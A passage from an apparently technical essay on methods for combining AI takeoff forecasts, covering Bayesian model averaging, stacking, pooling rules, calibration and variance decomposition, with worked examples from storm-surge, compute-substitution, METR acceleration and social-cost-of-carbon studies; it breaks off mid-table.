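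Even two models of the same quantity need an error term. A differential equation gives an exact curve, and real data never fall exactly on it, so the modeller has to decide how large a miss to tolerate. Suppose one equation implies that AI is now improving at 1.5 times its old pace, another implies 2 times, and the measured figure is 1.9. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second equation's weight rises from 50% to 99.9%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it rises only to 57%.

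The ranges modellers allow for parameters matter in the same way. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter whose estimate will probably fall between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to 100 barely changes the fitted value but divides the model's posterior probability by about ten. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, adds that this sensitivity does not fade as the sample grows. Developers of takeoff models set most of their ranges by judgement, so widening a range out of caution would shift weight from that model to rivals whose ranges had not been widened.

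Plentiful data can also be irrelevant to the forecast. For example, the two capability equations from Cunningham and colleagues have identical likelihoods until algorithms outrun training compute, so earlier data cannot shift the weights between them. A model could even gain weight because its developers had tuned it to the early period, then do worse than other models in the period being forecast.

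The average still has some value. Steel argues that averaging is the formal Bayesian response to uncertainty of any kind, including uncertainty about models, and that choosing a single model produces false precision. In one of his examples, research on whether the death penalty deters murder, the estimated number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9 depending on the modelling assumptions. Reporting only one of those models would have hidden the disagreement.

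A forecaster who relies on one takeoff model gives all the others a weight of zero, which is also a credence and a hard one to defend. A mixture obeys the laws of probability and makes the weights explicit, so other people can dispute them, though it is only one of several ways to combine forecasts. The label "Bayesian model averaging" seems wrong, however, because readers will reasonably assume that evidence has sorted the good models from the bad. Calling it "a mixture weighted by the forecaster's credences" would lead them to ask whose credences they are.

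### Averaging with real likelihoods

*Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (Wong, Klufas and colleagues, 2017) applies Bayesian model averaging where the data exist. It estimates the 100-year storm surge, the water level that the sea has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year, from tide gauge records covering 137 years at Delfzijl in the Netherlands and 89 years at Norfolk, Virginia. Its four models all combine a rate at which extreme surges occur with a distribution of their heights. In the simplest model, both stay constant over time. The others let more and more features vary with the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure.

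| What varies with the oscillation | Prior weight | Weight at Delfzijl | Weight at Norfolk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Frequency of extreme surges | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Frequency and spread of heights | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Frequency, spread and shape of the upper tail | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

All four models assign a probability to every recorded surge, and past surges are a reasonable guide to those in 2065, the projection year. The list of models is not strictly M-closed, since Wong and colleagues accept that other climate variables may matter too. Still, the weights reflect how well each model matched the record, and anyone with the same data and priors can reproduce them.

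After 137 years of observations, the weight on the simplest model at Delfzijl had risen only from 0.25 to 0.42, and the three alternatives together still held more than half the weight. The ranking of the models did not settle until the record was about 70 years long.

Takeoff modellers should not copy how Wong and colleagues computed the combined range. Their 90% range for the present-day surge at Delfzijl is 0.49 metres wide, while each separate model's is between 0.81 and 0.85. They attribute the narrower range partly to agreement among the models. But they drew one value from each model and took a weighted average of the four, whereas the BMA formula mixes whole distributions. If the draws are independent, averaging them with these weights cuts the width to about 58% of a single model's, or 0.48 metres, whether or not the models agree. Mixing the distributions would have left the combined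 range about as wide as each model's.

### When every model on the list is wrong

With an M-open list and plenty of data, BMA puts almost all the weight on one wrong model. Likelihoods multiply across observations, so the weight of a model that does slightly better on average grows exponentially relative to the others. Yao and colleagues note that this model is the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much less log probability a model assigns to the data, on average, than the true process does.

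Suppose that new AI systems break some benchmark record in half of all months, at random. Model A gives a record an 80% chance each month and Model B gives it 30%. Both are wrong, but B is closer by this measure. If records fall in exactly half of the months, equal prior weights develop like this:

| Months observed | Weight on A | Weight on B | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
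| 10 | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 20 | 6% | 94% | 33% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 30% |

The right answer is 50%, and the forecast moves further from it as data accumulate. Bayes' theorem is working correctly here, but it gives the probability that each model generated all the data, assuming that one of them did. As Li and Dunson point out, these weights only compare the models with one another, so a poor model can get a very high weight if the others are worse.

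Stacking answers a different question, namely which mixture of the models predicts best. It picks the weights w that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where n is the number of observations, yᵢ is one of them and y₋ᵢ is all the others. Each model has to predict every observation from the rest, and the weights go to whichever combination gives the observed outcomes the highest probability. In the example, stacking gives A a weight of 40% and B 60%, and the combined forecast is exactly 50%. The two kinds of weight also mean different things. In Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, a BMA weight is the probability that one model produced the whole data set, while a stacking weight estimates the probability that the next data point will come from that model.

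BMA can collapse onto one model in practice, even with a small sample. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 candidate statistical models of the losses that American counties can expect from natural disasters. With data from only 20 counties, BMA gave one of the hurricane models a weight of 1.000, while stacking put most of its weight on two other models (0.759 and 0.238). The two methods predicted losses in ten other counties about equally well, but BMA's weight implied a certainty about the model that the data did not support.

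Stacking doesn't solve the lack of takeoff data, because it chooses weights by comparing each model's predictions with observed outcomes. Forecasters could stack takeoff models on monthly benchmark results, if the models predicted any, but the weights would then be the best ones for predicting benchmark results, not necessarily takeoff.

### Two answers from 27 observations

One study comes close to giving takeoff modellers a real likelihood, and it shows how poorly that can work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the CES formula used by several takeoff models, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so Davidson and Houlden's ρ of 0 corresponds to a σ of 1, and the AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155 corresponds to a σ of 0.87.

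Whitfill and Wu use Jones's equation for algorithmic progress, with research effort given by a CES combination of labour and compute. If AI can do all the labour and compute stays fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, AI labour can substitute for additional compute, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, compute caps total research effort, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, growth explodes only if σ is above 1.

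To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 firm-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose over the period while computing got much cheaper. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. A second specification replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, on the theory that larger models need larger tests. The regression does this by adding training compute as a control.

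| Specification | Estimated σ | R² | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute and labour | 2.58 | 0.857 | λ > β |
| Frontier experiments and labour | −0.10 | 0.982 | β < 0 |

The estimated elasticity is negative, which is impossible in the theory, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions about a software explosion, depending on which equation is used.

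BMA seems made for this situation. Whitfill and Wu did not weight their two specifications, but the published figures are enough for a rough calculation. A common shortcut, which Li and Dunson describe, uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and makes each weight proportional to exp(−BIC/2). The second regression has one more parameter and leaves 1.8% of the variance unexplained, against 14.3% for the first. The gap between their BICs is

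27 × ln(0.143/0.018) − ln 27 ≈ 56 − 3 = 53

Starting from equal weights, that gives odds of about 300 billion to one in favour of the second specification. A forecaster who accepted these odds would consider it settled that a shortage of compute rules out a software explosion unless ideas get easier to find.

The odds come from the way Whitfill and Wu constructed the data. They had no figures for each company's research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The outcome in both regressions is the logarithm of research compute per employee. With K for training compute and H for headcount, it equals

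ln(K/3H) = ln K − ln 3 − ln H

The second regression adds ln K as a control, so K appears on both sides. Algebraically, it is a regression of headcount on training compute and relative prices with the signs reversed. Training compute grew enormously over the decade, and the control accounts for that growth automatically, so an R² of 0.982 is very weak evidence about how research works. The one-third rule also makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data can't show how well labour substitutes for experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

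The BIC shortcut is also crude. For the four storm-surge models at Delfzijl, it would give the simplest one 89% of the weight, whereas the full calculation gave it 42%. And it treats the 27 firm-years as independent, although they come from four companies following much the same trend.

Rejecting the second specification would not show that the first is right. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results "qualitatively similar", but moving from above 1 to below 1 changes the condition for an explosion. Restricting the sample to 2020 onwards gives 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could be on either side of 1. Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both specifications. They also assume that AI did none of the research labour before 2025, so the estimates describe how companies trade off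 human researchers against chips. The trade-off might be different for a million AI researchers.

### What the evidence of November 2026 can test

METR has since gathered better data. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal records and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration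 over the next year.

Inferring structure from this requires working back from the pace of progress to the amount of labour behind it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if training compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ is 1, as Cotra assumes, the boost to labour must be the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find raises the estimate to around ten times, close to the 12-fold boost that Anthropic staff informally report.

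That agreement looks like support for the assumed equation, but another equation would fit almost as well. With equal weights on the two inputs and fixed experiment compute, the labour required is as follows:

| Speed-up in research | Labour needed if σ = 1 | If σ = 0.87 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 4.3 times | No amount is enough |
| 3 times | 9 times | 11 times | No amount is enough |
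| 10 times | 100 times | 370 times | No amount is enough |
| 30 times | 900 times | 63,000 times | No amount is enough |

A doubling or tripling of research speed is evidence against the last column, where compute is a severe bottleneck. It can hardly distinguish between the first two columns, which differ at that speed by less than the error in any staff survey. They differ clearly at tenfold or thirtyfold speed-ups, which nobody has observed.

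Even the case against a severe bottleneck depends on how much compute Anthropic's researchers had. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more chips for experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. In Tadepalli's equation, where labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour if compute stays on trend, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. The second figure would hold for any σ. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Outsiders can't easily check either account, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October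 2026* (2026).

METR's other November study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concerns time horizons and tests public models on skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the length of task AI can complete doubling every four months, and the update, which adds much longer tasks, finds some abilities still improving exponentially. This bears mainly on when AI will automate coding, which the AI Futures Model partly extrapolates from the same measure. The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%,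 although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is harder to tell whether the trend is exponential or faster, though the original AI Futures Model's dates depend heavily on the answer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted more flexible curves to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and scored them on held-out data. Takeoff models can't yet be compared this way. In Fithian's results, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A bend in the trend may therefore come from using task length as the scale rather than from a change in the pace of AI progress.

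The choice of data also affects which models BMA favours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster would therefore favour models that predict faster progress if they scored them on benchmark tasks, and slower progress if they used internal work. Neither data set is wrong, and BMA does not provide a way to choose between them.

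Some of METR's newer tasks come closer to testing research taste, which drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. Newsroom America describes one in which AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. This is some evidence that taste lags behind coding. But whether the model produces a taste-only singularity depends on how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows, and a single round of results isn't enough to measure that rate.

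Other observations could distinguish the structures better. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise a company's total output of code only up to a limit. If that other work originally took half of researchers' time, output could at most double. A several-fold increase in a company's useful output of code would then be evidence against strict bottlenecks. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly, which would avoid the problems with their company data.

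All of this evidence comes from a period in which people still do part of the research, and progress depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Once AI does all the research, the pace depends on the returns to research effort, the minimum time each cycle of improvement takes, and how far software is from any limit on its performance. Today's acceleration provides little evidence about any of these.

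In Davidson and Houlden's model, with the other parameters at their median settings, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last if the returns to research effort, r, are 1.2, and about 5% more if r is 0.8. METR's estimates of Anthropic's current pace differ by a factor of 2.6 depending on the method of analysis. If measurements were still that uncertain after full automation, software would have to double about 11 times, a 2,000-fold improvement, before the difference in pace between the accelerating and slowing cases was as large as the measurement uncertainty.

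## Rules for combining the models' forecasts

Two forecasters can agree on the models and the weights and still publish different forecasts, because there is more than one way to average probabilities. Suppose one takeoff model gives a 5% chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, another gives 60%, and both forecasters weight the models equally. Depending on the rule, the combined chance can be as low as 15% or as high as 32.5%. (The example assumes that the models forecast the same event, which existing takeoff models mostly don't.)

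### Three ways to average

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

P(E) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(E)

Here E is an event, Pᵢ(E) is its probability under model i, and wᵢ is that model's weight. With equal weights, forecasts of 5% and 60% combine to 32.5%. The total at the bottom of a scenario tree is a linear pool, and so are the forecasts from Bayesian model averaging and stacking, which differ only in how they set the weights. Researchers often use the rule in surveys without naming it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, which is a linear pool with equal weight on each economist.

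The logarithmic pool averages log odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% means odds of 1.5 and 5% means odds of 0.053. For a yes-or-no event, the combined probability P satisfies

ln(P/(1−P)) = Σᵢ wᵢ ln(Pᵢ/(1−Pᵢ))

With equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of 1.5 × 0.053, or 0.28, which is a probability of about 22%. For a whole distribution, the rule multiplies the models' probability densities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

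p(x) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(x)^wᵢ

Quantile averaging works on lengths of time. A model's quantile Qᵢ(θ) is the length that takeoff stays below with probability θ, so Qᵢ(0.5) is the median. The rule averages the models' lengths at each level of probability:

Q(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(θ)

The figures of 5% and 60% aren't enough for this rule, which needs each model's full distribution. Suppose both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale with the same spread, and the slow model's median is four years. The fast model's median must then be about 0.8 years. With equal weights, the rules give:

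| Rule | Chance of under one year | Median | Middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 32.5% | 1.8 years | 0.4 to 8.2 years |
| Logarithmic pool of the yes-or-no event | 22% | | |
| Logarithmic pool of the whole distributions | 24% | 1.8 years | 0.6 to 5.3 years |
| Quantile averaging of years | 15% | 2.4 years | 0.8 to 7.1 years |
| Quantile averaging of the logarithm of years | 24% | 1.8 years | 0.6 to 5.3 years |

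The logarithmic pool gives 22% or 24%, depending on how finely the forecaster divides the outcomes before pooling. The linear pool gives 32.5% either way.

The linear pool has a different problem, which is that its result depends on whether the forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are pooled. Suppose that under both models, some observation is three times as likely if takeoff will last under a year as it is otherwise. Updating first raises the models' forecasts from 5% to 14% and from 60% to 82%, and their average is 48%. Pooling first gives 59%. The logarithmic pool gives 46% in either order. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula can avoid both problems.

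The order of the steps does not affect the linear pool's result, however, if the forecaster also updates the weights. The fast model gave the observation twice the probability that the slow model did, so Bayes' theorem raises the fast model's weight from one half to two thirds. The weighted average of the updated forecasts is then also 59%.

### When one model rules an explosion out

A logarithmic pool gives an event zero probability if any model with a positive weight does. For example, Ord's equation with a fixed generation time can't produce a singularity, so a forecaster who gave it even 1% of the weight would have to put the chance of a singularity at zero.

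Probabilities close to zero have nearly the same effect. If the fast model stays at 60% and the weights stay equal, the results are:

| Slow model's chance of takeoff in under a year | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32.5% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 1 in a million | 30% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 30% | 0 |

If one model's probability drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the linear pool hardly changes, but the logarithmic pool falls by a factor of about 30. Takeoff modellers have almost no basis for telling such small probabilities apart. A modeller who runs 1,000 simulations and gets no takeoff shorter than a year will report zero, while a colleague who runs the same model a million times may find a few.

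*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the linear pool's lack of a veto as a disadvantage. That makes sense when the pool combines agents, each of which should be able to block outcomes it detests. In a takeoff model, a probability of zero usually reflects something the equations leave out, which is a poor reason to overrule every other model.

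The best argument for the logarithmic pool is that log odds measure the strength of evidence. In a thought experiment in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), forecasters start from the same probability and then each receive different evidence. The pool gives the probability that someone with the same starting point would reach if their evidence had the group's average strength. The pool also has a good record on real forecasts, according to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022).

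A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the linear pool with the case of two experts who give probabilities of 1% and 10% to someone who knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which expert to trust. The logarithmic pool gives about 3.2% and the plain average 5.5%. If one of the experts is right, and each is equally likely to be, the correct probability is 5.5%. Takeoff models often disagree in this way. For example, whether labour can make up for scarce computing power without limit is a fact about AI research, and the models' different answers don't come from separate pieces of evidence that a forecaster could average.

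### Averaging lengths, speeds and runs that never finish

Even after choosing a rule, a forecaster who wants a single number has to decide what to average. Suppose takeoff lasts 1, 4 or 15 years, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean length is

0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.7 years

The median is 4 years, because the chance of a takeoff that short or shorter passes one half there. A forecaster could also average speeds, measured as the share of takeoff completed per year:

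0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 1/15 = 0.345

At that speed, takeoff would last 1/0.345, or 2.9 years.

The results differ because long takeoffs contribute most to an average of lengths, while short ones contribute most to an average of speeds. The 15-year scenario accounts for 67% of the mean length but 6% of the mean speed, while the one-year scenario accounts for 3% of the length and 58% of the speed. Averaging speeds gives a shorter takeoff than averaging lengths unless every scenario has the same length.

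The right average depends on what is being estimated. If a monitoring programme costs $1 billion for every year that takeoff lasts, its expected cost is $6.7 billion. If progress within each scenario is steady, the expected share of takeoff completed in the first year is 34.5%. The figure of 2.9 years has no such use, since it isn't an expected duration. This mistake is easy to make with a model that outputs the pace of progress, because averaging its runs and then converting the result into a duration looks harmless.

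Runs that never reach the endpoint make the mean length infinite, so a modeller who wants a finite mean has to set a time limit. Suppose 0.05 of the weight moves from the 15-year scenario to one in which takeoff stalls for good. The mean is then 8.5 years with a limit of 50 years, 11 years with a limit of 100 and 56 years with a limit of 1,000. Dropping the stalled runs is worse, because the mean falls to 6.3 years and the added chance that takeoff never finishes makes takeoff look faster. The median is 4 years in all these cases, and it stays finite as long as more than half the weight is on takeoffs that finish.

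Stalled runs also distort quantile averaging. Suppose one model gives a 2% chance that takeoff never finishes and another gives 30%. An equally weighted linear pool gives 16%. Quantile averaging of lengths gives 30%, because an average that includes an infinite length is infinite. Quantile averaging of speeds gives 2%, because the average speed is zero only when both speeds are zero.

### What the calibration results require

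Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove that a weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, so its probabilities are less decisive than they should be.

Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each see a separate clue that is right in 80% of cases. Each gives 80% when their clue is favourable and 20% when it isn't, so both are calibrated. When both give 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, because two independent clues point the same way. The linear pool still gives 80%. So does the logarithmic pool with equal weights, since it averages the evidence from the two clues when that evidence should be added.

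Ranjan and Gneiting correct this by passing the linear pool through the cumulative beta distribution, a curve that can push probabilities away from 50%. With both parameters set to 3, the curve turns 80% into 94% and leaves 50% unchanged. In the takeoff example, it turns 32.5% into 20%, or into 25% with both parameters set to 2. Forecasters have to estimate these parameters from past outcomes, as *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes, but there are no past takeoffs.

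The theorem requires forecasts to be distinct and calibrated. Takeoff models' forecasts are distinct, but they probably aren't calibrated, and nobody can check whether they are. The AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that happened within three months, which suggests that their ranges were too narrow.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that linear pooling tends to widen forecasts relative to the outcomes. A pool of well-calibrated forecasts is therefore too wide, but pooling can help when the individual forecasts are too narrow, and they think this explains much of its success in practice. For takeoff, the extra width probably corrects in the right direction, though nobody knows whether it is enough.

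*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compares the linear pool with quantile averaging. Both give the same mean, but quantile averaging always gives a lower variance. It also did better on economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation, both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

The mathematical part applies to any takeoff models whose means and variances are finite, so it fails once some runs never finish. The finding about accuracy is harder to transfer to takeoff, because economists forecast growth and inflation repeatedly and can use the outcomes to see which rule works. Other data also support the opposite conclusion. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested the rules on 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 questions with known answers.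 A standard statistical test rejected the accuracy of quantile averaging in 28 of the studies and of the equally weighted linear pool in only two.

Cooke's explanation is that the width of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If one model puts takeoff at one year, plus or minus a few months, and another puts it at 15 years with the same margin, quantile averaging produces a forecast of eight years, plus or minus a few months, a range to which both models assign almost no probability.

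When no outcomes are available to choose between the rules, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend the linear pool if the models represent different possible futures, and quantile averaging if they are noisy estimates of the same distribution. In a simulated epidemic, two of their models assumed that immunity wanes and two that it doesn't. The linear pool did better for 84% of simulated outcomes when forecasting total cases, which depend heavily on that assumption. Quantile averaging did slightly better, for 54%, when forecasting peak cases, which hardly depend on it.

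The disagreement between takeoff models about limits on compute or the speed of the improvement loop looks much more like the total-cases example. But Howerton and colleagues drew every simulated outcome from the range of assumptions that their models covered, whereas the actual takeoff may fall outside the range that takeoff models cover.

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* that linear pools tend to give ranges that are too wide in short-term epidemic forecasting. For longer-term COVID-19 projections, where the models were more overconfident, a linear pool that dropped the highest and lowest probabilities worked best. With only four takeoff models, dropping two would discard half the forecasts, including the most alarming one.

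### The social cost of carbon

The US government has already averaged structurally different models for policy. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, and federal agencies used estimates of it to judge whether regulations were worth their cost. In 2010, the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) gave equal weight to three models:

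- In DICE, damage rises with the square of warming and reduces investment, which lowers output in later years.
- PAGE treats the exponent as uncertain, anywhere from 1 to 3, and gives catastrophes their own probability.
- FUND adds up eight sectors, some of which also respond to how fast temperatures rise, and warming benefits some regions.

The working group chose these models because economists commonly used them for this purpose, peer-reviewed research frequently cited them, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relied on them. It gave little reason for weighting them equally beyond "bearing in mind their different limitations". It had so little data linking warming to economic damage that it saw no better option short of starting its own research programme. The models' damage estimates also differed widely. For small amounts of warming, FUND's estimate was well below PAGE's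 5th percentile, while DICE's was close to PAGE's 95th.

The group published four values for 2010. Three of them, $5, $21 and $35, were averages across the models at discount rates of 5%, 3% and 2.5% a year. The discount rate sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. Choosing it is partly an ethical question, so the group reported a separate result for each rate instead of averaging across rates. The fourth value, $65, was the 95th percentile across all three models at the 3% rate. Quantile averaging gives the same mean as the linear pool, so it would have left the $21 unchanged, but it could have changed the $65.

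A later assessment, *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon*, found the official estimates hard to interpret because they combine many models, scenarios, regions and types of damage. A reader given only the average can't tell which damages contribute most to it. The government's estimates rose notably when it updated them in 2013. The *Technical Update of the Social Cost of Carbon* used new versions of the same three models and kept the averaging, so the increase came from changes within the models.

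Takeoff forecasters could copy much of the procedure. The group ran all three models with the same assumptions about the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and the same scenarios for population and growth, and all three results were in dollars per ton. Takeoff models would first need a common start and end point and a shared assumption about the growth of computing power. Publishing each model's result beside the average would address much of the later criticism.

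### Matching the rule to the purpose

If a government's models use different equations, the linear pool is the best way to estimate the probability that takeoff will last less than a year. It keeps a fast takeoff in the forecast even if one model rules it out, and it is the only one of the three rules that treats each model's weight as the probability that the model is right. Howerton and colleagues warn that the linear pool can exaggerate the chance of extreme events and prompt needlessly drastic action, but that misusing quantile averaging can leave decision makers unprepared, which is probably the worse mistake for takeoff.

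The logarithmic pool is better suited to combining several people's estimates of one branch in a scenario tree, such as the chance that a company's computing power doubles within a year. Their estimates should draw on somewhat different evidence, and nobody should give a probability near zero without a strong reason.

Quantile averaging makes sense for combining several people's guesses about the same parameter if the guesses differ mostly because of noise. Cooke also recommends it for interpolation. For example, a forecaster who has run a model with mild and severe chip shortages could use it to estimate the result for a moderate shortage.

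Planners who need a deadline should take it from the pooled distribution. If safeguards must be ready in time with 90% probability, the deadline is the 10th percentile of takeoff length. In the two-model example, that is about five months under the linear pool and ten months under quantile averaging of years. The mean length is useful mainly for estimating costs that accumulate each year, and only if reported with the time limit used for runs that never finish.

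The choice of rule may not matter for a particular decision. If a government would act on any chance above 10%, every rule in the two-model example leads to action. If it would act only above 30%, only the linear pool leads to action, and the government should know that the choice matters before it settles on a rule.

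## Splitting the spread within and between scenarios

A combined forecast can be wide because the outcome is uncertain in every scenario, or because the scenarios lead to different outcomes. The law of total variance separates these two sources of spread. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. In words, the law is that total variance equals the average variance inside the scenarios plus the variance of the scenarios' means. In symbols:

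Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Y is the outcome, S is the scenario, and E is an average weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The first term is the within-scenario variance, which would remain on average if the forecaster learned which scenario was coming. The second is the between-scenario variance, which learning the scenario would remove.

Suppose takeoff lasts 2 years on average without frictions, with a standard deviation of 1 year, and 7 years with them, with a standard deviation of 3. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the overall mean is 5 years, and the two parts are

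Within: 0.4 × 1² + 0.6 × 3² = 5.8

Between: 0.4 × (2 − 5)² + 0.6 × (7 − 5)² = 6.0

The total variance is 11.8, so 51% of it lies between the scenarios. With only two scenarios, the between-scenario variance also equals w(1 − w)d², where w is one scenario's weight and d is the gap between the means. Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the between-scenario variance.

The law needs a finite variance, so it works for yes-or-no events, whose variance is P(1 − P), but not for the length of a takeoff that might never finish. In the earlier two-friction tree, the chance of superintelligence within three years ranges from 20% to 60% across the four ends, but differences between the ends account for only 12% of the variance. Someone who knew which end was coming would still be quite unsure of the outcome. Scenarios can still matter when the between-scenario share is small, since a government might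 well prepare differently for a 60% chance than for a 20% one.

### A dispute about AI or about economics

Economists have used this law to find out why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so much. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of the extra annual growth from AI, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Twelve are below 3 points. The other two, 18 and 30, come from models in which AI eventually automates all work. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, assumes that AI affects 20% of tasks in the United States and that companies can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks.

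Cunningham attributes most of the dispute to different expectations about AI's capabilities: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If that is right, economists who agreed on what AI will be able to do would mostly agree on growth.

Acemoglu's formula gives some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. For the 4.6% of tasks, with a 27% saving in labour costs on each, it gives a productivity gain of at most 0.71% over ten years. Scaling that up to every task gives about 15% over the decade, or 1.4% a year, which is still far below 18% or 30%. This extrapolation is not Acemoglu's or Cunningham's, and it applies a formula meant for small changes to a large one. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from economic mechanisms, such as the reinvestment of extra output in more chips, which GATE assumes.

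### The survey

Karger and colleagues put the question to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents.

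The survey used LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, which describe what AI can do in research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics at the end of 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

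The scenarios cover capabilities but not adoption. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration might delay the use of AI in any scenario. Many of the frictions in a takeoff tree therefore operate within each scenario.

The economists' answers were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
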